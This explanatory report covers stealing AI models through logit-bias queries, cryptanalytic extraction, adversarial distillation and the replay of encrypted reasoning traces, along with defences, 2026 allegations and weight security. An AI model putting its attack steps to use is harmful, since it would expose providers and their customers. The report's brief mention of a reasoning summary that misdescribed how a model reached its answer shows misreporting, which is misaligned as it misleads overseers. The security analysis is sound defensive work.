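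Computers round their numbers, so in practice no column is perfectly redundant. Carlini and colleagues therefore used singular value decomposition, which splits the answers into independent directions and measures how much the answers vary along each. This variation falls sharply after the last real direction. On the open model Pythia-1.4B, the drop appeared at 2048, the model's true width, once they had sent slightly more than 2048 prompts. On GPT-2 Small, the method returned 757 instead of its width of 768, because that model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

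The same decomposition also yields the matrix **W**, but only as **WG**, where **G** is an unknown *h* × *h* matrix. A model with matrix **WG** and hidden vector **G**⁻¹**g** gives the same scores as the original, so here too no query can tell the two networks apart. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains how to narrow the ambiguity. A normalisation step near the end of the model puts the hidden vectors on a sphere, so the scores lie on a stretched sphere, and fitting its shape leaves only a rotation or reflection unknown.

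An API (the interface through which other companies' software sends queries) typically returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, and no provider returned a full list of raw scores. The API also accepted a "logit bias", a number that the customer could add to a chosen token's score to make that token more or less likely. Carlini and colleagues used this feature to add a large bias *B* to four tokens at a time, so that the API returned their log-probabilities along with that of the token that was already most likely. Each log-probability is a token's score minus a term that all tokens share, so subtracting the top token's log-probability from a biased token's cancels that term. Subtracting *B* then gives the difference between the two tokens' raw scores. Repeating this across the vocabulary gives every token's raw score relative to the top token's.

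With OpenAI's permission, they tried the attack on five of its models.

| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

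The paper's main cost figures are under $20 for the matrices of ada and babbage together and under $2,000 for the matrix of the cheaper GPT-3.5-turbo variant. OpenAI confirmed all five widths but asked the researchers not to publish the last two. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently discovered the same weakness and estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4096, for less than $1,000 in queries.

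OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive, but they did not remove every source of information. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes an OpenAI API that still offered logit bias and the log-probability of the most likely token. A customer could raise another token's bias step by step until that token became the most likely, and the bias needed gives the gap between the two tokens' scores. This takes many queries per score, whereas the original method read four scores from one query.

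The attack did not recover the rest of the model. In Meta's LLaMA 7B, whose weights are public, the last matrix has 32,000 × 4,096 entries, or about 2% of the model's weights. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the layers below, where the operations are non-linear, and no immediate practical consequences of learning the last one. A model's width does give some indication of its overall size, which developers often keep secret. The result matters mostly as a precedent, because until then nobody had extracted precise weights from a commercial language model through its ordinary interface.

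### Exact recovery of small networks

Researchers can recover an entire network if it is small and consists of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a bias, passes the total on if it is positive, and otherwise outputs zero. As the input changes, the network's output follows a straight line until a neuron switches on or off, which bends the line.

A network with one input and one neuron might compute 3 · max(0, 2*x* − 1). Its output stays at zero until *x* = 0.5 and then rises with a slope of 6. An attacker who locates this bend can work out the ratio of the neuron's bias to its weight. With many inputs, the attacker measures how the slope changes at the bend in each direction, which gives all of the neuron's incoming weights up to a common factor.

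The sign of that factor is harder to find. The function 3 · max(0, 1 − 2*x*) also bends at 0.5, and its slope increases by the same 6, from −6 to 0. In this tiny network, attackers can tell the sign from which side is flat, but in a larger one other neurons add slopes on both sides. Once attackers have the weights and signs of the first layer, they can calculate its output for any input and move on to the second.

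Cryptographers took up the problem because a neural network, like a block cipher (a standard method of encryption), alternates linear and non-linear steps. The weights correspond to the secret key. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov began this line of work in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020). Their attack recovered a digit classifier with 100,000 parameters (weights and biases) in less than an hour, using about 3 million queries. But the time to find the signs grew exponentially with the number of neurons, and for years attackers rarely got beyond the third layer.

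Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) found in *Navigating the Deep* that greater depth not only increased the work the method required but also exposed errors in it. At deeper layers, the measurements often supplied too few independent equations, so the attack returned wrong weights. The attack also wrongly attributed bends from later layers to the layer under attack. After correcting both problems, the researchers recovered almost all the weights of networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each. Theirs was the first complete attack whose running time grows polynomially, meaning no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. The copies came within 0.04% of the original output on 73% of the input space.

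The largest of those eight-layer networks has about 25,000 parameters. The attacker also needs favourable conditions, including knowledge of the architecture, freedom to submit any numbers as input, and raw outputs that the target computes in 64-bit arithmetic. A typical commercial service offers none of these.

### Why depth and bare labels raise the cost

If a classifier returns only a label such as "dog" or "cat", the attacker can't measure slopes but can still find the decision boundary, the surface on which the label changes. The competitor located the same kind of surface by halving intervals, but a ReLU network's boundary consists of many flat pieces. It bends wherever a neuron switches, so an attacker can follow the boundary and use its bends to locate where neurons switch.

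Following the boundary takes many queries, and each deeper layer takes more. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a digit classifier with 64 neurons in each of its first three hidden layers. The attack tried to recover only the weights without their signs. The first layer took about 21 million queries and the second about 1.8 billion. For the third, 4.9 billion queries recovered 26 of the 64 neurons. At Amazon's 2016 price of a hundredth of a cent per prediction, the queries for the second layer alone would cost about $180,000.

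Chen and colleagues also report that recovering the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a classic image classifier, took about 2.1 billion queries from labels alone. These layers detect local patterns in an image. An earlier attack that used raw outputs needed about 160 million queries. The two attacks use different methods, so the thirteenfold difference is only a rough measure of how much hiding the raw outputs hinders extraction.

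Neurons that almost never switch make depth a more fundamental obstacle. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, trained 20-layer networks with 256 neurons per layer and found neurons whose chance of switching shrank exponentially with depth. If a neuron is off for one input in a billion, an attacker may need a billion inputs to see it switch once. Missing a neuron that is always off doesn't harm the copy, because that neuron contributes nothing, but missing even one that is always on can make the attack fail, because it affects every later layer.

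Ito and colleagues got around this by inferring that neuron's weights from bends that neurons in the next layer cause. The copy then matches the original as long as the neuron stays on, which it almost always does. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026), the same three researchers carried out the first complete label-only attack on trained deep networks. They knew the architecture and worked out the weights from queries alone. The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, and the copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 inputs. Those inputs were random noise, so the figure doesn't directly show how often the labels would match on real images.

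These methods are far from able to extract a commercial language model, for reasons that Carlini and colleagues list. Language models take tokens as input, which an attacker can't adjust by a millionth to measure a slope, and their APIs return numbers of limited precision. The models also contain components such as attention, which relates the tokens of a text to one another, and are far larger than any network that researchers have extracted this way.

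Research is removing some of these obstacles. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) recovers the directions of the hidden weight vectors in one building block of a language model, even though that block has no sharp bends. The attacker must choose the numbers that enter the block and read the raw numbers that leave it, which a customer typing text can't do. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) studies attention in a simplified setting and states that no immediate consequences for real systems are expected.

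### What limiting the answers buys

Every attack described so far becomes harder if each answer reveals less, but honest users lose the same information. The most obvious restriction is to return a label without a score. In tests by Tramèr and colleagues, this raised the number of queries needed about 50-fold for simple yes-or-no models and 100-fold for models with several classes, but the totals were still only about 2,000 and 26,000 queries on average. For the CV tool, hiding the score would mean telling recruiters only whether an applicant is above or below the cut-off. They could no longer see which rejected applicants narrowly missed it and might deserve a second look.

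Showing only a few scores is a weaker restriction than it seems. *What do your logits know?* (2026) tested what an outsider could learn from the top 20 scores, the kind of access a standard API gives, and found that they were enough to predict, better than chance, attributes the query had not asked about.

Rounding barely affects honest users, since no recruiter needs a score to five decimal places, but it also does little to protect simple models. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding probabilities to four or five decimals had no effect on equation solving. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened the attack, but it still did far better than one that used only labels. In the two-number example, rounded probabilities of 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38 give weights of about 1.95 and −0.98 and a bias of 0.49, which are close enough to predict most decisions. The CV tool's whole-number score from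 0 to 100 is about equally coarse. Rounding should hinder the cryptanalytic attacks on raw outputs much more, because they depend on very precise measurements of slope. Attackers could then fall back on the label-only versions, which take more effort.

Query limits work best against attacks that need very many queries. A cap of 1,000 CVs a day would not slow the theft of a 100-input logistic model. An attacker who reads four scores per query needs roughly a million queries to find a hidden width of 2048. Under the same cap, this would take one account almost three years, but a hundred accounts could finish in eleven days. To prevent that, a provider would have to pool and inspect the queries of all its customers, which Carlini and colleagues consider a significant privacy risk. A strict cap would also block an honest employer on the last day of a hiring round.

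*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes a variant that slows attackers down without a fixed cap. Each customer's computer must solve a small puzzle before it gets an answer, and the provider adjusts the difficulty. According to the survey, this works best against attacks that rely on huge numbers of queries, so it would do little for a simple model.

Narrower restrictions can stop a particular attack with less disruption to customers. To protect the projection layer, a provider could replace logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens. Customers could still ban a word but could no longer make one more likely, as some do to control the model's output. The provider could also refuse queries that combine logit bias with log-probabilities, which Carlini and colleagues estimate would make their attack about ten times as expensive. They also made GPT-2 Small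 appear 1024 dimensions wide instead of 768 by adding random noise in extra directions. The noise was too weak to change the model's predictions noticeably, but adding it requires some extra computation for every answer.

Defences that change the model itself have a shorter track record. TraintoDefend, the first defence designed specifically against cryptanalytic extraction, makes the model's weights similar to one another. Its developers reported that existing attacks did not succeed within 48 hours. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) presents an attack designed to overcome it. Withstanding old attacks for a limited time is weak evidence that a defence will withstand new ones, so a provider who relies on such a defence should expect to revisit it.

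The CV tool's weights are fairly safe from extraction, because its model is far too large for equation solving or the cryptanalytic attacks and its web page shows no token probabilities. The tool's abilities are less well protected, because a competitor can train a rival model on the scores and justifications that every customer receives. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) examines six such attacks, all of which need only the text of the answers.

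## Training a rival model on another model's outputs

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. Distillation becomes adversarial when the student's developer has no permission to use the teacher's outputs this way. Adversarial distillation is the most practical way to copy the CV tool.

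### How a student learns from a teacher

The competitor picks an open-weight model as the student and gathers 20,000 CVs, real or invented. It submits each one through a customer account and saves the answer. It then fine-tunes the student to produce the same answer for the same CV.

The student learns one token at a time. It reads the CV *x* and the tool's answer up to some point, and assigns a probability *p* to every possible next token. The training program looks up the probability of the token *y*ₜ that the tool actually wrote, and adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total

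loss = −Σ ln *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

If the tool wrote "supervised" and the student assigned that word a probability of 0.02, the word adds 3.9 to the loss. Once the student assigns it a probability of 0.6, the word adds 0.5. After training on millions of tokens, the student learns to treat experience, licences and career gaps much as the tool does.

A teacher can also grade several answers written by the student, and reinforcement learning then makes the highly graded answers more likely. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, alleges that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric for this purpose.

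Neither method recovers any of the teacher's weights. The student keeps its own architecture and can be larger or smaller than the teacher. It resembles the teacher most on the kinds of question it was trained on, so a student trained only on warehouse CVs would learn little about how the tool scores nurses. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in April 2026 that distillation lets foreign developers release models that "appear to match" American ones. A student that scores well on a familiar test may still be worse than its teacher on other kinds of question.

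The student may also lack the teacher's safeguards. Some safeguards are separate software, such as the filter that checks the CV tool's justifications for offensive content, and the competitor never receives that software. Others are behaviors of the model itself, such as refusing dangerous requests. The student learns these only if its training examples include refusals, which the competitor can leave out.

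Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that distillation can give a student model dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) raises a similar concern that harmless answers on coding and defensive security may teach skills that also help an attacker. Both companies rely on internal research. The student is likely to lose the original model's safeguards, but this isn't inevitable because its developer can add new ones.

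### Why reasoning traces are worth more than answers

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. For the warehouse manager, the model might write in its trace that the forklift licence has expired, but that the job description puts supervision first and the manager has supervised twelve people. The answer might contain only a score of 78 and one sentence of justification. A student model trained on the trace can imitate each step instead of having to infer from the answer alone which facts mattered.

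*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which other researchers put 10,000 questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and used the answers to train small student models. A student trained on the answers alone solved 68.4% of the problems in a mathematics test. Another solved 76.0% after also training on plausible reasoning steps, which a separate model had made up from the visible answers and summaries. Someone copying a model can therefore get some of the benefit of its reasoning without seeing the real trace.

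In a study of coding and defensive security, OpenAI trained two student models that started from the same pretrained model. One learned from exact reasoning traces, and the other from what users normally see: final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use. After fine-tuning, the student trained on exact traces usually did better. After further training, it kept its lead only when it could use the most computation tested, and the other student did better with less computation, according to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*.

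Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all hide the raw reasoning trace. They return it to the customer's software in encrypted form, sometimes with a readable summary, and the software sends the encrypted block back with the next request so that the provider doesn't have to store it. In July 2026, Panfilov and colleagues found that the providers had not tied these blocks to the conversation or customer they came from, and often not to the model either. An attacker could give a stronger model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same provider and get it to write the reasoning out.

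On most of 120 programming problems, the recovered text was about as long as the reasoning the provider had billed for. This is good evidence that the text was accurate, though the researchers did not have the original reasoning to compare it with. They estimated that decoding 10,000 traces would cost about $720. They told the providers before publishing, and by August the attacks no longer worked.

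### Who alleges what, and on what basis

Most of the evidence for large-scale copying comes from the US government and the companies that say their models were copied. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It traced the accounts through IP addresses, request metadata and shared infrastructure, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

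In September 2026, Anthropic reported further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. The largest, by Alibaba, peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day.

| Company | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million (14 days) |
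| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | Over 3.4 million (17 days) |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 (20 days) |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| SenseTime | None | No count |

These figures measure traffic, not how much any student model improved. Zhipu used most of its exchanges in one ten-day period to clean up material it had already collected. Outsiders cannot check the logs behind the figures.

On 8 September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of the companies' strategy.

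The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the teacher models for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025, months before either of those models. The agencies may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes attempts to extract hidden reasoning. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI logged 16,000 requests that fitted an extraction pattern, from more than 4,000 users. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI then found related activity across more than 15,000 users and attributed a core group to people associated with Moonshot. OpenAI could not tell whether a single actor was behind all of the activity. It did not publish a success rate, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based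 Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

The accusations agree on many points, although they are not fully independent because both companies share their findings with other developers and the government. Five of the six companies named by the agencies also appear in Anthropic's September report, and the replay of encrypted reasoning that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot and DeepSeek resembles the weakness that Panfilov and colleagues found independently.

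China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the agencies' advisory the next day. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports the ministry's position that the accusations are groundless and that distillation is a normal practice that US companies also use. The ministry's defence of distillation does not depend on the accusations being false.

Moonshot denied in July that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that a Moonshot employee mocked the claim that K3 had copied Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 became public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, which would have left Moonshot 15 days to train a frontier model.

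That is a good argument against Fable 5 being the main source of K3's abilities. It is a weaker argument against K3 having been fine-tuned on Fable 5's answers late in training, and it does not address copying from older models. Anthropic's account of Moonshot's campaign is mostly about Anthropic's older Opus models, whereas the agencies allege that Moonshot used significant amounts of Fable 5 data to train K3.

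### Whether ordinary queries can be an attack

A single query in a distillation campaign can look ordinary. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for rigorous data analysis with complete reasoning, which a paying analyst might well send. The wording of a query therefore cannot determine whether distillation is an attack.

Those who call this kind of copying an attack point to how the copiers got access. Anthropic describes networks of accounts that use false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen API keys, and that replace each banned account with a new one. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the networks also evade a geographic restriction. Copiers who extract hidden reasoning obtain something the provider does not offer to any customer.

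Training a rival model on another model's outputs can also harm third parties. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days, and that some contained login credentials and internal code.

OpenAI and Anthropic also stress the loss of safeguards. This loss is a reason to worry about the student model, but it does not show whether the copying was an attack, because a model distilled with permission or trained from scratch may also lack safeguards.

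The other view is that the companies are describing a breach of their terms of use. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that the practice often involves breaking a developer's terms or licence. Some of the AI experts Shen cites object that a model's output is not copyrighted. In the English text of its statement, in Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, the Chinese ministry argues that the terms are unfair because of their "overly broad geographic restrictions".

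The accusers have also trained on other people's work. Anthropic settled a lawsuit for $1.5 billion in September 2025, after authors accused it of downloading books in bulk from pirate libraries (Fortune, 2026). The settlement covered roughly 500,000 works. This makes it awkward for Anthropic to argue that learning from someone else's output without permission is theft, though it has no bearing on stolen payment cards.

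Separating the acts that the campaigns combine makes the disagreement easier to handle. If the competitor opens one account in its own name, pays for 20,000 scores and trains a student model on them against the terms of use, it has broken a contract, but calling that a cyberattack uses the word too broadly. If it invents 300 employers to get around a ban, it is deceiving a security control, which is an attack even though every query is ordinary. Extracting a hidden trace is also an attack, even if the competitor uses an account in its own name.

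Buying transcripts is harder to classify. Anthropic alleges that SenseTime bought conversations from intermediaries who had recorded them. Such a buyer need not query the teacher model at all, and the users whose conversations the intermediaries sold may have the strongest grounds for complaint.

### Whether Article 15(5) covers distillation

Article 15 will apply to the CV tool's provider, but not to Anthropic or OpenAI unless they provide a high-risk system themselves. Distillation, like other copying through queries, does not alter the tool, so paragraph 5 covers it only if "confidentiality attacks" include copying that leaves the tool unchanged. This wider reading is more natural, because otherwise the term would cover little more than copying in preparation for a later attack.

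Even on the wider reading, it is debatable whether distillation breaches confidentiality, because each score goes to a customer who is entitled to see it. Only the 20,000 scores together reveal how the tool rates people, which the company wants to keep secret. Extracting hidden reasoning is more clearly a breach, because the provider withholds all of it.

OpenAI says the operators in July neither broke its encryption nor entered a database. Similar conduct could still fall under paragraph 5, because OpenAI had to close a vulnerability that let one user replay another's encrypted reasoning.

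It is also unclear whether "unauthorised third parties" includes a paying customer who is allowed to query the tool but not to train on its answers. If breaking the terms of use makes a customer unauthorised, the company could change the scope of a security law by rewriting its terms. A better test would be whether the customer got round a technical control, such as an account ban or the encryption of a trace.

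How much protection the company owes also depends on the risk to health, safety and fundamental rights, which are the Act's concern. A rival selling a similar tool does not directly harm applicants, but someone could use a faithful copy to find wordings that fool the original. Applicants who paid for those wordings would then push others off the shortlist. The case for a duty under Article 15 is therefore stronger when someone copies the model to prepare an attack than when the copying only reduces the company's sales.

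### Detecting, hiding and altering

A cap of 1,000 queries a day per account would have stopped almost none of this traffic. Anthropic's February figures work out to about 670 exchanges per account, and Alibaba's traffic on its busiest day works out to fewer than 860 per account. The requests OpenAI logged in July averaged about four per user over two days.

Providers look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and thousands of variations on the same prompt. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. But when Anthropic removed one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

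Such monitoring reduces users' privacy. Anthropic's September report, for example, describes what individual users had typed into Kimi and DeepSeek before those companies forwarded the conversations.

Honest businesses can send traffic that looks like distillation. Anthropic lists huge volume in a narrow area and highly repetitive prompts among the hallmarks of distillation, and a CV-screening company that rented a commercial model instead of running its own would send that kind of traffic.

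Hiding a model's reasoning removes the most valuable training material, and binding the reasoning to its context keeps it hidden more securely. Panfilov and colleagues recommend that providers record the customer and conversation inside the encrypted block and link it mathematically to the preceding messages, so that the block is useless elsewhere. Some providers have moved in this direction. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing the messages that precede reasoning. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that OpenAI's API now discards the reasoning if someone edits an earlier message. Binding can interfere with legitimate software that shortens a long conversation or switches models partway through.

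OpenAI tested its new protections with automated attackers that adapted to the model's responses. Attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning in the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. These are large improvements in OpenAI's own tests, but the average success rate can understate the risk because attackers reuse whatever works. Anthropic describes a company that tried over 12,000 techniques, found a few that succeeded and built a larger campaign on them. At 0.2%, 12,000 attempts would still produce about 24 successes.

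Panfilov and colleagues also point out that better encryption can't stop people from getting a model to repeat its earlier reasoning. The model has to read that reasoning to continue a conversation.

Hiding the reasoning trace also harms honest users. O'Shei argues that people who run AI agents need the trace because it often contains the first sign that an agent is going wrong. Summaries are an imperfect substitute. In one case that Panfilov and colleagues decoded, Claude Opus 4.8 had recalled the answer to a competition problem at the start, while the summary described a step-by-step derivation. They also found 62 API keys and 33 passwords in the hidden reasoning of sessions that users had published. Those users often had no way of knowing what the encrypted blocks contained.

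The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers sent to customers suspected of copying a model, so that the rival model learns from bad examples. But most suspects may be innocent. Suppose 100 of a provider's 100,000 customers are copiers, and its detector catches 95% of copiers but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 95 copiers and 999 honest customers.

A customer who gets slightly worse answers may never find out, while one whose account is blocked can complain. If the CV-screening company were among the 999, applicants would receive wrong scores and the accuracy stated in its instructions for use would no longer be correct. The copiers might be less affected, since the agencies report that copiers run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. Secretly altering answers is hard to justify for any model that other people's high-risk systems depend on. Blocking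 the account or asking for proof of identity does less harm when the suspicion is mistaken.

### Proving that one model copied another

A provider that cannot prevent copying may still want to prove it. The simplest evidence is a student model that identifies itself as the provider's model. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research organisation Redwood Research, found that Kimi K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This suggests copying but is weak evidence, because conversations with Claude are common on the internet and a model could pick up the name from them.

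Panfilov and colleagues looked for a deeper resemblance, or fingerprint, by starting K3's reasoning with a short fragment of Claude Opus 4.8's hidden reasoning and letting K3 continue. K3's style moved towards Claude's, and in some cases its visible answer was almost the same as Claude's. Hidden reasoning is much rarer online than ordinary answers, so this resemblance is harder to explain as an accident. The researchers call the analysis exploratory, and a similar style does not show how K3 acquired it.

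A watermark is a pattern that a provider deliberately adds to its model's text. In one common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves at each step, and the model slightly favours words from one half. Readers don't notice, but a student model trained on enough of this text may pick up a trace of the same preference. Suppose an unmarked model would use favoured words 50% of the time, and the suspected student uses them in 5,200 of 10,000 cases. If the cases are independent, the standard deviation is 50, so the excess of 200 is four standard deviations. An excess at least this large would occur by chance about three times in 100,000.

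The CV tool could carry such a mark in the wording of its justifications, but a score between 0 and 100 leaves little room for one, and changing the scores would be unfair to applicants. The competitor could weaken the mark by rewording the justifications before training or mixing in other data. Even a clear result would show only that the competitor's model had learned from the tool's text, not whether the competitor got that text by using fake accounts, buying transcripts or collecting justifications that recruiters had posted online.

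## Theft of model weights and leakage of training data

Copying the weight file gives a thief the complete model without the queries that extraction and distillation require. The thief also avoids paying for the data, computing power and research that went into training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief would also need the architecture, but might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

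The developer loses control of a model as soon as its weights are stolen. Google DeepMind (2025) warns that someone with access to the weights can remove most safeguards. Usage logs and account bans don't help either, because they work only on the developer's own servers. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes the same problem with models that anyone can download.

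A company cannot cancel a stolen copy of the weights as it can a stolen password. If someone stole the CV tool's weights to search for wordings that raise an applicant's score, the company could retrain the tool so that those wordings stopped working. But the stolen copy would still score CVs as well as before, and a rival could keep using it.

File size gives the largest models some protection. At one megabyte per second, a terabyte takes nearly twelve days to copy, which gives the developer time to notice. The CV company might have much less time. If it used LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the base model unchanged, the weights it needs to keep secret might be 20 million numbers in a 40-megabyte file. Copying that file at the same speed would take 40 seconds, and the thief could download the base model legally.

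RAND cites two leaks of model weights, neither of which involved a break-in. In 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and the weights soon appeared online. In early 2024, Mistral's chief executive confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of Mistral's models. The most detailed public accusations of 2026, from Anthropic, OpenAI and three US security agencies, concern distillation rather than stolen files. These public cases are weak evidence that weight theft is rare, because many national security experts told RAND that most of the advanced state operations they knew of had never become public.

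### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report introduced the five security levels, SL1 to SL5, that developers now use to discuss weight theft. Each level describes the attackers a system should be able to withstand and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multi-factor authentication, access logs |
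| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Interfaces that make copying hard, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on output rate, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weight storage on an isolated network, eight independent layers |

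To build the levels, RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. Experts estimated which attackers could carry out each one, and RAND assigned defences accordingly. Strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another, because a thief needs only one route. SL2 would be a reasonable target for the CV company, but it does not cover insiders, such as an engineer who takes the 40-megabyte file to a competitor.

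The levels are based on expert judgement, and the experts agreed much less about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve, partly because some of the necessary hardware did not yet exist. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since provided a first set of requirements, but this does not show that anyone can meet them.

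Research know-how is also worth stealing, and it is harder to contain than weights because an employee can pass some of it on in a short conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes security levels for this know-how that parallel those for weights.

### What developers have committed to

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to meet their obligations under the AI Act, including Article 55's duty to protect the most capable models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025) calls for each signatory to set a "Security Goal" specifying which attackers its defences should stop. These must include insiders and non-state outside attackers. The chapter mentions the RAND report as guidance against which signatories can describe their measures, but it does not require a particular RAND level.

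Under the chapter's more specific measures, signatories are to keep a register of every device that stores unreleased weights, encrypt the weights in storage and transit, and decrypt them only into temporary memory. Where appropriate, they should also use confidential computing, in which the processor shields data from the rest of the machine while working on it. A signatory may substitute another measure that achieves the same objective. The chapter also treats the model as a possible insider threat and calls for isolated environments to stop it from copying itself to outside systems.

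The commitments are hard to compare because each developer chooses its own goal. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* took effect in April 2026. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, it sets "Security Level 2+" for misuse risks, which means RAND's SL2 plus protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. This level does not cover the state-backed groups that SL4 is meant to stop.

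Anthropic keeps its existing "ASL-3" protections and extends them to insiders, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. It also recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive, and names SL4, but this recommendation is weaker than a promise. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company once committed to pausing development if it could not put the required protections in place in time. Anthropic now argues that some of its earlier commitments make sense only if competitors match them.

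### Reading weights from power and radio signals

A side-channel attack obtains secrets from physical or incidental signs of a computation, such as its duration, power use, electromagnetic emissions or network traffic, so the attacker does not need to open the weight file.

Power consumption can reveal a weight because it depends partly on the numbers that a chip handles. In a simple model of this leakage, the chip uses more power when a number has more ones in binary. Suppose a chip multiplies a secret weight by the known inputs 1, 3 and 5. If the weight is 3, the products are 3, 9 and 15, which contain two, two and four ones. If it is 5, the products are 5, 15 and 25, which contain two, four and three ones. An attacker who measures low, low and high power can conclude that 3 fits better. Real measurements are noisy, so the attacker repeats them many times and picks the candidate weight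 whose predicted power consumption correlates best with the recordings, known as traces.

Electromagnetic emissions carry similar information. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes an earlier attack, BarraCUDA, that took around 15 million traces over ten days on a small Nvidia graphics processor. The attacker needed physical access, the model's architecture and control over the inputs.

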